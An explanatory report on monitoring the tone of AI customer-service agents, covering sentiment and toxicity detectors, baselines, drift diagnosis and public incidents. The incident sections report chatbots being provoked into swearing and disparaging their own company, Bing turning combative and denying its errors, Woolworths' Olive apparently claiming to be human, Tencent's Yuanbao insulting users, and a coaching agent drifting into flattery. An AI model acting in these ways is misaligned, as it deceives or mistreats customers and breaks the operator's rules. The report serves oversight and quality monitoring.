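# Monitoring the tone of AI customer-service agents: detecting drift and aggression

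## What a tone monitor measures and how it works

A conversational agent, or agent for short, is an AI system that talks with customers by text or voice on a company's behalf. An employee who does the same work is a human agent. Companies now let agents reply without a person reading each message first, so they need another way to notice when an agent becomes rude, sarcastic, overfamiliar or hostile. A tone monitor scores the agent's messages, raises an alert when the scores look wrong, and sends the messages behind the alert to a reviewer.

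Contact centres have traditionally checked their human staff by having trained evaluators score a small sample of calls against a rubric. The sample is typically less than 5% of calls, according to *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), and often under 1%, according to Google Cloud's *Overview* of Quality AI, a product that automates the scoring.

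Sampling is riskier with an AI agent because the same model and instructions run in every conversation, so one fault repeats across thousands of them. *Agentic AI CMA publishes guidance on consumer law and DMCCA risks*, the law firm TLT's summary of papers from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), gives the example of an agent that keeps misstating customers' cancellation rights and quickly causes widespread harm. Curtness caused by a badly worded instruction would spread in the same way.

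Testing before release helps but has limits. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that such tests mostly take place in controlled settings and that a model can answer the same input differently each time. They also found no trusted common standard for monitoring after release.

A company also can't just hire people to read everything. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) cites research on vigilance in which even motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than half an hour. The paper describes how the US company Grow Therapy monitors an AI coach that it offers to therapy clients between sessions, which had about 350,000 conversations in ten months. The coach is not a customer-service agent, and three of the paper's five authors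 work for the company, but few other accounts describe a whole monitoring system in live use.

### Tone, sentiment, toxicity and implied impoliteness

A message's tone is the attitude it conveys towards the listener, which may be courteous, curt, mocking or threatening. "Order number. Now." is curt, though it contains no rude word. What counts as a fault depends on the operator, the company that runs the agent. A jokey greeting may suit a games shop but be wrong for a funeral insurer. Tone drift is a shift away from the tone the operator intended, within one conversation or across many.

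Sentiment is how positive or negative a text is, usually expressed as one score. "I love these shoes" is positive and "the zip broke" is negative. Sentiment is a poor substitute for tone because customer service involves a lot of bad news. A polite refusal might read, "I'm sorry, but I can't refund this without a photo. I know that's a nuisance." A scorer that goes by the words will tend to rate this as negative because of "sorry", "can't" and "nuisance", although the tone is considerate. Sarcasm produces the opposite error. "Wonderful, a photo of your thumb. Thank you so much, that's a great help" mocks the customer in almost entirely positive words.

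Toxicity is language likely to offend people or drive them away, such as threats, slurs and insults like "Only an idiot would pack it like that." The standard scorer in research has been Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Jigsaw's *How it Works* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". The service also gives separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity. A condescending or overfamiliar message can score low on all of these and still be one the operator would never want to send.

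Implied impoliteness is rudeness conveyed by context instead of rude words, as in sarcasm or insincere thanks. The linguistics paper *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* gives the example "thank you … for ruining my day", where a polite formula clashes with the words after it. The words can also clash with the situation. "Thank you so very much" is rude when the speaker says it to someone who has just damaged their car, and no scorer can tell that from the words alone. Perspective API has this limit. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that it takes a short text without information about the speaker, the target or the earlier conversation, and gives that text the same score in every setting.

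A scorer that relies on rude words may miss more of an agent's rudeness than of a customer's, because most human rudeness is open. *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* cites a study of face-to-face disputes in which 89.3% of the impolite utterances used conventional formulas. In the paper's own experiment, though, ChatGPT's replies often implied impoliteness instead of using outright insults. A small study that the paper cites suggested that listeners judge implied impoliteness more harshly than the open kind, other things being equal.

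### Where the scores come from

The simplest signal is a count of words or patterns from a fixed list, called a lexicon. Counting takes little compute and anyone can check the result, but it misses anything not on the list. It can still settle an argument about style. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI used counts to confirm a verbal habit after users complained of overfamiliarity.

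A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled and gives each message a score, often between 0 and 1. The operator picks a cut-off and flags messages that score above it. A Perspective API score of 0.8 does not mean there is an 80% chance that a customer-service message is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection that was half toxic and half not, and no company's customer traffic has that mix.

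An LLM judge is a large language model instructed to grade messages against a written rubric. It can read the whole conversation, so it has a chance of catching sarcasm. Grow Therapy uses one to score every conversation on qualities such as empathy and safety. Judges need checking against people. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) checked GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 this way on telecom and retail calls. They scored the same calls under three set-ups to see whether the grades depended on the set-up. They favour a mixed system in which people score the measures that need more context.

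Internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it produces text, provide a signal that does not depend on wording. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded average activations while three models played a wide range of characters, from consultant to ghost, and again while each model behaved normally. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and the position of each new reply along that direction shows how far the model has moved from its default character. For one of the models, Llama 3.3 70B, the traits least like the default included "sarcastic", "petty" and "flippant", which makes the measure relevant to tone. However, a model can move away from its default character without being rude. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually lacks.

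The last signal is the customer's reaction, which can be a complaint, a request for a human agent, or a fall in the customer's own sentiment. These reactions are easy to confuse with the agent's tone. According to Google Cloud's *Sentiment analysis*, its contact-centre software measures only the customer's sentiment. Yet the software displays the average in a "Sentiment Score" column beside each agent's name, where a manager could mistake it for a rating of the agent's politeness.

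### Counting a detector's mistakes

A detector can flag acceptable messages and miss rude ones. Precision, recall and the false positive rate measure these errors. The invented transcript below shows the agent's ten messages in a complaint about a damaged parcel, with verdicts from a human reader and from a detector that relies mainly on negative and insulting words.

| No. | Agent's message (invented) | Human reader | Detector |
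|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hello, thanks for getting in touch. What is your order number? | Acceptable | No flag |
| 2 | Thank you. The parcel left our warehouse on Monday. | Acceptable | No flag |
| 3 | I'm sorry, but I can't refund this without a photo. I know that's a nuisance. | Acceptable | **Flag** |
| 4 | Wonderful, a photo of your thumb. Thank you so much, that's a great help. | Rude | No flag |
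| 5 | The damage needs to be visible in the picture. | Acceptable | No flag |
| 6 | Only an idiot would photograph the wrong side of the box. | Rude | **Flag** |
| 7 | The new photo is clear, thank you. | Acceptable | No flag |
| 8 | Stop whining or I'll close this stupid claim. | Rude | **Flag** |
| 9 | As I have now explained three times, refunds take five days. | Rude | No flag |
| 10 | Your refund of £40 is on its way. | Acceptable | No flag |

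Precision is the share of flagged messages that the detector was right to flag. The detector flagged three messages and two of them were rude, so precision is 2/3, or 67%. Recall is the share of real cases that the detector flags. The human reader found four rude messages and the detector caught two, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable messages that the detector flags. It flagged one of the six acceptable messages, so the false positive rate is 1/6, or about 17%.

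All three figures depend on the human verdicts, which are open to dispute. If another reader judged message 9 firm but fair, recall would rise to 2/3 and the false positive rate would fall to 1/7, with no change in the detector. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all messages that are rude, so the precision measured on a transcript with this much rudeness would not hold for ordinary traffic.

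### From a logged message to an alert

Monitoring starts with a log. In *What Is AI Behaviour Monitoring?*, a trade guide for customer-service managers, Carter (2025) recommends recording enough to replay each interaction: the prompt, the documents the agent retrieved, its actions, its output and the customer's response. The log should also include the versions of the model and instructions in use at the time, because without them nobody can later match a change in tone to an update.

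The software then separates the speakers, so that a customer's swearing does not count against the agent. Contact Lens, a contact-centre tool from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sorts the words in a chat under "Agent", "Customer" and "System". A bot may fall under "System", according to AWS's *Search conversations analyzed by Contact Lens*, so an analyst who searches only the "Agent" text could cover every human employee but miss the AI.

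Next, a detector scores each of the agent's turns, preferably with the preceding messages as context, and the monitor combines the scores by conversation and by day. Averaging can hide a hostile message. Contact Lens rates sentiment from −5 to +5 and can report a speaker's average for a conversation. An agent with nine messages at +2 and one at −5 would average +1.3, which is still positive. A single threat matters more than nine greetings, so it makes sense to keep the worst message and the number of flagged messages as well. Contact Lens can also search for a "sentiment shift" between the beginning and end of a contact, which finds conversations that started well and went wrong.

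A daily figure means little without a baseline. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data as a baseline, then updating it weekly for an agent that is still changing and monthly or less often for a stable one. Updates are needed because a baseline fixed at launch will eventually flag every day as abnormal. But a regularly updated baseline can treat a slow decline in courtesy as normal. An operator can guard against this by keeping the original baseline for comparison as well.

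When a score moves far enough from the baseline, the monitor raises an alert. AWS recommends sending changes in behaviour to human review and keeping them separate from security alerts, which need immediate escalation, so that staff are not overwhelmed by warnings that all seem equally urgent. Reviewers then read the conversations. At Grow Therapy, they read more of the low-scoring and unusually long ones, plus a random sample of those the software had not flagged. Only the random sample can show what the detector misses. Scult and colleagues found that clinicians confirmed poor quality about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones, so the automatic scores did help reviewers find poor conversations, though not infallibly.

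The last step is to rewrite the agent's instructions, change its settings, adjust the detector's cut-off or hand conversations to people. Company procedure determines which member of staff chooses among these.

### Checks before and after sending

A check can run before the customer receives a reply if it needs only the reply and the conversation so far. Lexicons, classifiers and LLM judges can all run this way, as can checks on the model's activations if the operator has access to them. Checking first delays the reply. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for agents whose replies appear piece by piece. In synchronous mode, the filter holds each piece of text until it has scanned it. In asynchronous mode, the text goes out at once while the filter scans it in the background. The filter then blocks whatever follows the first bad passage it finds,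 but the customer may already have read that passage.

In Grow Therapy's system, one language model writes the coach's reply while another checks the client's message for signs of danger, and the reply is sent if the second model finds none. This protects a client in crisis, but it would not stop a sarcastic answer to a harmless question, because the second model doesn't check the reply. Only the later scoring of the conversation could detect that. False positives also do more harm in a live check, because a wrong flag interrupts a real person. Grow Therapy's reviewers found that the safety check was needlessly sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources, and the company adjusted the threshold.

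The customer's reaction, the score for the finished conversation, the daily trend and a human reviewer's judgment are available only after a reply is sent. Checking replies one at a time can stop a slur, but it cannot detect that an agent has become slightly colder over several days, because each reply may be acceptable on its own.

### Changes that look alike on a dashboard

If the daily tone score gets worse, the agent may be drifting within its conversations, starting courteously and becoming less so as they go on. Scult and colleagues describe similar drift in an AI coach, although it became too agreeable rather than rude. Reviewers noticed that the coach sided with clients in their quarrels with other people. The team found that the amount of earlier conversation in the model's memory contributed to the problem. Over many turns, the coach adopted the client's view and increasingly mirrored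 the client's emotional stance. The team shortened the memory, and the coach's score for avoiding flattery improved.

Customers sometimes ask an agent to change its tone, so a change within a conversation is not always a fault. *ConvoDrift* (Kotalawala, Dilranga and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 15,727 artificial conversations built around such requests, for instance to make a draft tweet more casual. It uses "drift" to mean the requested change, which is almost the reverse of the word's meaning in monitoring. Its labels are still useful because they record separately whether the user asked for a new style and in which direction the reply's style moved. A monitor that scores only the agent's words, without the customer's request, cannot distinguish a requested change from an unrequested one.

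Alternatively, an update to the model or its instructions may have changed the agent's behavior. Its opening messages would then shift along with its later ones, starting on a particular date. Operators can catch this by asking the agent the same test questions every day. *PRISM* (2026) describes a system that does this for agents on the commercial platform Yellow.ai and aims to detect a change within 24 hours. If a test that used to pass now fails, the software drafts a corrected prompt for the operator to review.

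Scores can also change when the agent has not. A delivery strike brings angrier customers and more refusals, which lowers sentiment scores even if the agent handles each request as before. The detector may also have changed. Hartmann and colleagues describe how researchers rescored a fixed collection of prompts with a later version of Perspective API, which Jigsaw had retrained without a version number or a list of changes. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. A company that relied on the service could have mistaken this change for an improvement in its agent's tone. Some companies will soon have to replace the detector, since Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as the service's last day.

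The safeguard is a reference set, a fixed collection of human-labelled messages that the operator rescores regularly. If those scores move, the detector has changed. Together with fixed test questions for the agent, it separates most of the possibilities:

| What has changed | Live scores | Fixed test questions to the agent | Reference set |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, within conversations | Worsen in later turns | Steady, unless the tests are long conversations | Steady |
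| The agent, after an update | Worsen from one date, opening turns included | Worsen | Steady |
| The customers | Worsen overall, less so among similar requests | Steady | Steady |
| The detector | Shift from one date | Shift, if the same detector grades them | Shifts |

The test questions are not enough on their own to detect drift in the agent. *PRISM* uses a language model to grade the agent's answers, so a newly failed test could mean that either the agent or the grader has changed.

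## Public incidents: how rude or erratic agents were noticed

Most of the well-known cases of rude or erratic agents became public when users posted about them online. The five cases below had different causes, so a tone monitor would have needed a different signal to catch each one. The DPD, Virgin Money and Woolworths cases involved customer-service agents. Microsoft's Bing chat and OpenAI's ChatGPT are general-purpose products, but they are included because Microsoft published an explanation of what went wrong and ChatGPT's users disagreed about whether there was a problem.

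### DPD's chatbot swears on request

In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, was trying to trace a missing parcel through the delivery firm DPD's online chat. The chatbot couldn't help him or put him through to a person, so he started playing with it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *AI chatbot calls itself 'useless,' writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings*, reports that he asked for a joke and then a poem, which began "There once was a chatbot named DPD, Who was useless at providing help". According to IBTimes UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears*, Beauchamp had asked only for a poem about a chatbot that can't do anything, so the agent added the company's name unprompted.

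Beauchamp also asked DPD's chatbot to recommend better delivery firms and to exaggerate its hatred of DPD. The BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer* reports from his screenshots that it called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world. The chatbot had said it was not allowed to swear, but when Beauchamp asked it to, it swore and promised to be "as helpful as possible".

Beauchamp described the exchange on X on 18 January, and one post about it drew 800,000 views in 24 hours. The chatbot's obscenity expressed enthusiasm, although Beauchamp's description, "swore at me", suggests hostility. The agent's fault was to go along with whatever the customer suggested, including statements no delivery company would want it to make.

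DPD blamed an error after a system update the day before and disabled the AI part of the chat. Quiroz-Gutierrez found the chatbot apparently back online by Monday 22 January. By the company's account, the fault lasted about a day, but outsiders can't check that. The chatbot might have written such a poem before the update if anyone had asked. DPD could find out by replaying Beauchamp's messages to the earlier version, provided it had kept that version and logged the conversation.

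Checking replies against a list of swear words before sending them would have stopped the obscenity. The poem is harder to catch because it contains no swear words. A rule that flags the company's name near negative words would catch it, but would also flag "DPD is sorry that your parcel is lost". An LLM judge could tell the two apart if its rubric included whether the reply disparages the company. DPD might also have caught both faults before any customer did by running a fixed set of test questions after every update, including requests to swear and to mock the company.

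### Bing chat turns hostile in long conversations

Microsoft announced an AI chat feature for its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023 and opened it to a limited group of testers. Within days, some testers reported that it was insulting them. The Independent's *Microsoft responds as 'Bing ChatGPT' starts to send alarming messages* says the chatbot could become combative and insisted to some users that the year was 2022. A reporter for the technology news site GeekWire had a long exchange in which the chatbot repeatedly made basic mistakes and denied being wrong. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose wrote that his conversation with it unsettled him so much that he couldn't sleep.

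Microsoft responded eight days after the launch with a post, *The new Bing & Edge*, which linked the problem to sessions of 15 or more questions, in which users could prompt or provoke replies "not necessarily helpful or in line with our designed tone". Microsoft gave two reasons: very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages. Microsoft added that it took a lot of prompting to produce the unintended style, so most people would never see it.

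Both reasons are plausible, but Microsoft published no data to support them, and they are hard to separate in ordinary use. A user quarrelling with a chatbot may well keep going, so long sessions could contain more hostile messages from users even if length itself did no harm. Separating the two would take an experiment that varies conversation length and the user's tone independently.

In a later post, Microsoft described a limit of six turns per conversation, with a counter under each reply. It also let users choose between "Precise", "Balanced" and "Creative" replies, and reported fixing some behaviours that had made replies "appear defensive or adversarial". A short conversation leaves less room for confusion or a quarrel, so the turn limit makes sense under either explanation, and any improvement after it would not show which explanation was right.

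A limit like this also cuts off polite customers. The invented parcel complaint in the previous section took ten messages from the agent, so a six-turn limit would have ended the conversation before the refund. Microsoft said it meant to raise the limit.

Customer ratings would have been a poor warning. In the same post where it acknowledged the off-tone replies, Microsoft reported that 71% of users' ratings of the AI-powered answers were thumbs-up. A chart of tone by turn number would have been more useful, because Microsoft said the trouble was concentrated late in long sessions. A record of the worst reply in each conversation would also have been more useful than the ratings.

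### Virgin Money's chatbot objects to the word "virgin"

In January 2025 David Birch, a financial technology commentator, asked a Virgin Money chatbot whether he could merge two ISAs (UK tax-free savings accounts). The chatbot's reply began "Please don't use words like that" and said the chat could not continue if he used such language. Hogg (2025), in *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word 'virgin'*, reports that the software had apparently treated the bank's own name as an insult. Birch posted a screenshot on LinkedIn and asked which words were now banned.

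The bank apologised under his post, told him that he could merge the accounts, and removed the chatbot. It also said, without explaining, that there was "more at work than just single word exception". According to a person familiar with the matter, the chatbot was one of the bank's older ones and used basic language processing. Redi, the bank's newer chatbot, did not repeat the error when given Birch's request. It is unknown how long the old chatbot had been telling customers off.

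A check meant to catch abusive customers flagged a harmless question from Birch, which led the agent to scold Birch for asking it. Most detectors would have missed the scolding, because it begins with "please" and contains no insult. An LLM judge would need to see Birch's question to recognise that the rebuke was undeserved.

An easier signal to monitor is how often the agent warns customers about bad language. The warning is a stock reply, so the operator can count it and read a sample of the messages that triggered it. The operator can also test the language check on ordinary questions that contain the names of the company and its products, which would very likely have exposed this fault before launch.

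### Woolworths' Olive talks about its mother

An agent can also put people off by being too friendly. In February 2026 customers of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths complained about Olive, an assistant that takes phone calls about orders and products. RNZ's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026) quotes a customer who gave a date of birth and then heard Olive "rambling about how its mother was born in the same year". This customer had only wanted to rearrange a delivery, according to Capital Business' *'Obnoxious' AI chatbot talked about its mother, customers say* (2026), a republished BBC report. RNZ also reports that another customer complained of "fake banter" and fake typing sounds, and that a third said Olive "kept claiming to be a real person".

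Woolworths said a member of its team had written Olive's birthday replies several years earlier to make it more personal, though the talk about a mother sounds like something a language model made up. In the University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026), Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, suggests that anything resembling a birthdate triggered a "fun fact" from an old decision tree, a set of fixed rules with prepared replies. Woolworths removed the birthday script. Its statement did not address the reports that Olive had claimed to be human.

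It is unclear why lines several years old drew a burst of complaints only in early 2026. Olive began as a chatbot on the company's website, according to The Sizzle's *Woolworths AI assistant keeps telling people that it has a mother*, but the recent complaints were about phone calls. This may partly explain the timing, since callers have to sit through a joke they could skip in a chat window. One of the angriest complaints was about wasted time.

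Olive would have been hard to catch with the usual alerts. Its small talk was friendly, so sentiment and toxicity scores would probably have looked fine. Comparing it with its past behaviour wouldn't have helped much either, because any recent baseline would have included the old lines. By Woolworths' account, the agent was following its script, so it had not drifted.

An LLM judge could have flagged the replies if its rubric barred the agent from claiming to have a family or a human life. A lexicon containing "my mother" would also have worked, but only if someone had thought to add the phrase. Complaints were the other available signal, provided that staff read them individually. Woolworths described customer feedback on Olive as "very positive" overall and said many customers had mentioned its personality. Gal warns, however, that customers tend to be more dissatisfied when an agent with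 a warm persona fails than when a plainly mechanical one does.

### ChatGPT's profanity and the operator's standard

In August 2026, ChatGPT users began sharing examples of the chatbot swearing in ordinary conversations. Jordan News' *ChatGPT uses profanity more frequently as users notice sudden shift*, which relays reporting by Business Insider, describes a recipe that included an expletive when it called for thinly sliced green onions. Another recipe suggestion was for "big ass kolaches" (kolaches are a kind of pastry).

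The swearing began around the time OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), dated 6 August, announced that free users would now get GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the technical document for the release, shows that paying subscribers got a new version of a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same day. The date alone therefore doesn't establish which model, if either, was responsible.

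OpenAI could investigate further by comparing its ChatGPT and Codex logs, because users of Codex, its coding tool, stayed on the July versions of both models. If the August versions caused the swearing, the rate of swearing should have jumped in ChatGPT on 6 August and stayed about level in Codex. OpenAI declined to comment on the cause, and it is not known whether it changed anything in response. One user, Alexis Boger, told Business Insider that the swearing seemed to taper off.

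Boger thought instead that ChatGPT had started to copy Boger's own "profanity-laced style". Other users agreed, but copying can't account for every case. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs*, Graham Barlow recalls that ChatGPT used the f-word before he had sworn in the chat, although he had written "God damn" and spoken heatedly about characters in a television series. Вильтовский's *ChatGPT начал ругаться матом*, a Russian article that collects Reddit comments, quotes a user who rejected the theory because they never swore. ChatGPT may have been matching an informal mood more than particular words. The evidence is limited to what a few users remembered or chose to share.

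Barlow's own theory concerned the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, which had been updated that week. It treats avoiding profanity as a guideline that the context of a conversation can override. But OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), published in February 2025, already contained that guideline and the example Barlow cites, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, so the guideline doesn't explain why the swearing increased in August 2026.

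Users also disagreed about whether the swearing was a fault. Barlow preferred the new style but added that not everybody would want it. An Australian user said it made conversations feel more natural. Boger found it a bit excessive at first.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if a user asks to be "roasted" (mocked for fun), the model should generally put that request ahead of its default policy against abuse. The same jokes from a bank's agent to a customer with a blocked card would be a serious failure. A toxicity classifier could give both replies the same score, so the operator needs a written standard for acceptable tone.

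The Model Spec lets a company that builds on OpenAI's models set a stricter rule, because a developer's instructions outrank a user's requests. If a company tells its agent not to swear, the agent should refuse a customer's request to do so. DPD's agent did not refuse such a request, whatever model it was running on.

Profanity is at least easy to measure. A daily count of profane words, split by model version, would show whether the rate had jumped after an update. A company that rents its model needs its own count, because its supplier may consider the new tone acceptable and never announce a change.

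### What incident reports leave out

The accounts above don't include how often the agents behaved this way. A post about DPD was viewed 800,000 times, but that doesn't show how many customers got a similar reply. Microsoft told Bing's testers that most of them would not run into the problem, but did not say how many had.

Screenshots from one model can badly mislead people about how often AI models swear, so it helps to measure the rate across many models. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (November 2026) reports that the analysis firm Vals searched the transcripts of 102 models for one swear word, its variants and a few milder outbursts. Vals found none in 88 of the models, but Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro swore in more than 8% of its transcripts.

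Those percentages can't be applied to customer service because Vals found the profanity almost entirely in the models' reasoning, the text a model produces before its answer, which users usually don't see. Runs that contained swearing succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 39% for all runs. An operator that logs reasoning should score it separately from the replies, or it will get alerts about rudeness that no customer read.

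News coverage also favours incidents that are funny or shocking. The GeekWire reporter who wrote about Bing admitted that such stories, including his own, risked "focusing on edge cases and unusual examples". Bing's chatbot produced a similar objection when the Associated Press requested comment, asking the agency not to "cherry-pick the negative examples", in a passage preserved by the programmer Willison. That reply is not evidence of how Bing usually behaved. Duller kinds of rudeness are probably under-reported, because few people would bother to post a curt "Order number. Now."

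Incident databases can inherit this bias. The OECD's entry, *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism*, consists of an AI-generated summary and links to news articles. The summary attributes the swearing to a software update and mentions that Beauchamp "tested the bot's limits", but leaves out that he had asked the chatbot to swear. A rise in such entries could mean that agents are getting ruder, more companies are using them, or journalists have become more interested.

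Beauchamp provoked the agent on purpose, and Microsoft's explanation implies that some Bing users did too. Rough language from users is common. *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report claiming that a third of US chatbot users have sworn at or insulted a chatbot. Many of them may have been frustrated rather than trying to provoke a reaction, but an agent that copies its user's tone would respond the same way to both. A customer-service agent has to cope with both, so provocation doesn't excuse a rude reply. But a viral exchange that the user provoked is little evidence of how the agent would treat a polite customer.

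Agents have also been rude or erratic without provocation. Birch asked an ordinary banking question, and Olive's callers had only given a date of birth. The clearest example is Yuanbao, a general-purpose chatbot from the Chinese company Tencent. In January 2026 a user asked it to debug and change some code. According to The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026), Yuanbao insulted him twice within two hours, and one reply read "Can't you debug it yourself?" EyeShenzhen (2026) translates another, which called him annoying and told him to get lost. The user said he had written nothing offensive. Tencent checked its log and confirmed that he had done nothing to trigger the insults, which it called a rare malfunction. Tencent's confirmation is stronger evidence than a screenshot, because the company had no obvious reason to clear the user if its log showed that he had provoked the chatbot.

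TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026) reports a similar incident in February. A man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a festive image on Chinese New Year's Eve and requested several changes, and Yuanbao produced an obscenity about his mother instead of the greeting. Tencent blamed abnormal outputs over multiple turns. Both users had asked for repeated revisions, but two cases are too few to show that the revisions were the cause. A toxicity classifier that checked replies before they were sent would probably have caught the January insults. If the February obscenity was part of the image, a monitor that scored only the chat text would have missed it.

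Gal argues that cases such as Olive and DPD show companies launching agents without adequate oversight. That may be a fair criticism of those companies, but public incidents can't show how well monitoring works in general. When a monitor blocks a rude reply, the customer never sees it and so can't post it, and the company has little reason to publicise it. Finding out how often this happens would require the operators' own records.

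## Drift measured in live conversations

Companies rarely publish findings from their own logs about an agent's tone. OpenAI has done so twice for ChatGPT. One account describes a verbal habit that grew over several months, and the other describes an update that OpenAI withdrew within days because it caused the model to flatter people. An operator of a customer-service agent could repeat much of this work with good logs.

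### How OpenAI found the goblins

The habit was using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. OpenAI first saw it clearly in November 2025, after launching its GPT-5.1 model. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%.

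OpenAI wasn't especially alarmed. Both figures are relative, and a rare word can almost triple in frequency and still be rare. One "little goblin" in an answer is harmless and may even be charming, so the habit became visible only when someone counted the mentions.

The discovery was also partly luck, because the researcher happened to notice the right words. An operator can rely less on luck by comparing how often every word appears before and after an update, then reading examples of the words that rose most, since counts alone don't show whether a word is a tic or is being used normally. When OpenAI later looked for other creatures, it classed raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

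A few months later, with GPT-5.4, users and staff noticed a bigger increase. This time the analysis pointed to people who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Its instructions told the model to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin".

To see how large that difference is, imagine 100,000 responses that contain 1,000 mentions between them. Nerdy would account for 2,500 of the responses and 667 of the mentions, or about 0.267 mentions per response. The other 97,500 responses would share 333 mentions, or about 0.0034 each. Dividing the first rate by the second shows that mentions were about 78 times as frequent under Nerdy. The imaginary totals cancel out, so the percentages are enough:

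(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

A gap that large is good reason to suspect that the setting caused the habit, but it doesn't prove it. People who choose a nerdy personality may ask more questions about fantasy games, which often include goblins. OpenAI reasonably argued that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly, but that doesn't address this possibility. Its better evidence came from the model's training.

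### How a reward spread the habit

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI had designed one reward to encourage the Nerdy style. Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the Nerdy reward scored the answers with those words higher. Because the task was the same, users' interest in fantasy games can't explain the difference.

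OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But when staff tracked mentions during training, they found that mentions had risen by nearly the same proportion in answers written without those instructions. Such a rise is easy to miss outside Nerdy because the starting rate is so low. If mentions doubled everywhere, a Nerdy rate of 20 per 1,000 responses would become 40, while a rate 78 times lower would go from about 0.26 to 0.51.

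The habit then reinforced itself through training. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model produced more answers mentioning them. Some of the model's answers went into the data for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for its next model, GPT-5.5, and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin".

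OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 dropped. Traffic figures suggest that total mentions would have fallen by about two-thirds if former Nerdy users had then seen them at the ordinary rate. The remaining third came from people who had never chosen the setting, so retiring it did not reduce those mentions.

GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause. Comparing mentions across personality settings had correctly shown where the habit was concentrated, but by then the habit was also in the training data.

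OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it relied on an instruction instead. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction, which appeared twice in the published prompt, barred goblins and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". A company that rents its model can't change the model's original training, so it would usually have to rely on a similar instruction. It should keep measuring the habit afterwards, because the instruction doesn't remove it and may work less well on the next version of the model.

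### Comparing releases and groups of conversations

Comparing releases can show when a change began, and comparing groups of conversations can show where it is concentrated, but both comparisons can mislead.

Comparing tone before and after an update mixes the update's effect with that of everything else that changed that week. An operator can more safely run both versions side by side for a few days and assign conversations to them at random. Both versions then face the same kinds of customer on the same days, so a lasting difference in tone probably comes from the update. If the versions never ran side by side, the operator can look for a product that kept the old one, as Codex kept it when ChatGPT began swearing in August 2026.

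An overall average can hide a serious problem in a small group of customers. Suppose 2.5% of an agent's replies are in Welsh and 4% of its replies in each language are curt. If an update doubles the rate in Welsh to 8%, the overall rate rises only from 4% to 4.1%, so Welsh-speaking customers would notice the change long before anyone watching the average.

Splitting traffic by type of request can also expose a false alarm, such as one caused by a delivery strike. In this invented example, the strike brings in more refund requests, which the agent has always handled more curtly:

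| Type of conversation | Share in a normal week | Share in the strike week | Curt replies in both weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order tracking | 80% | 50% | 1% |
| Refunds | 20% | 50% | 4% |

If conversations of both types are equally long, the overall rate of curt replies rises from 1.6% to 2.5% even though the agent treats each kind of request exactly as before, so the increase isn't evidence that its manners have worsened. The operator can check this by weighting the strike week's rates by each type's share of conversations in a normal week, which brings the figure back to 1.6%. If the adjusted figure had also risen, the agent would be the more likely cause.

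Useful ways to group a customer-service agent's conversations include request type, language, channel (voice or text) and any personality setting. With more groups, each contains fewer conversations, and the rate in a small group can jump by chance. A jump needs a statistical test before anyone rewrites the agent's instructions.

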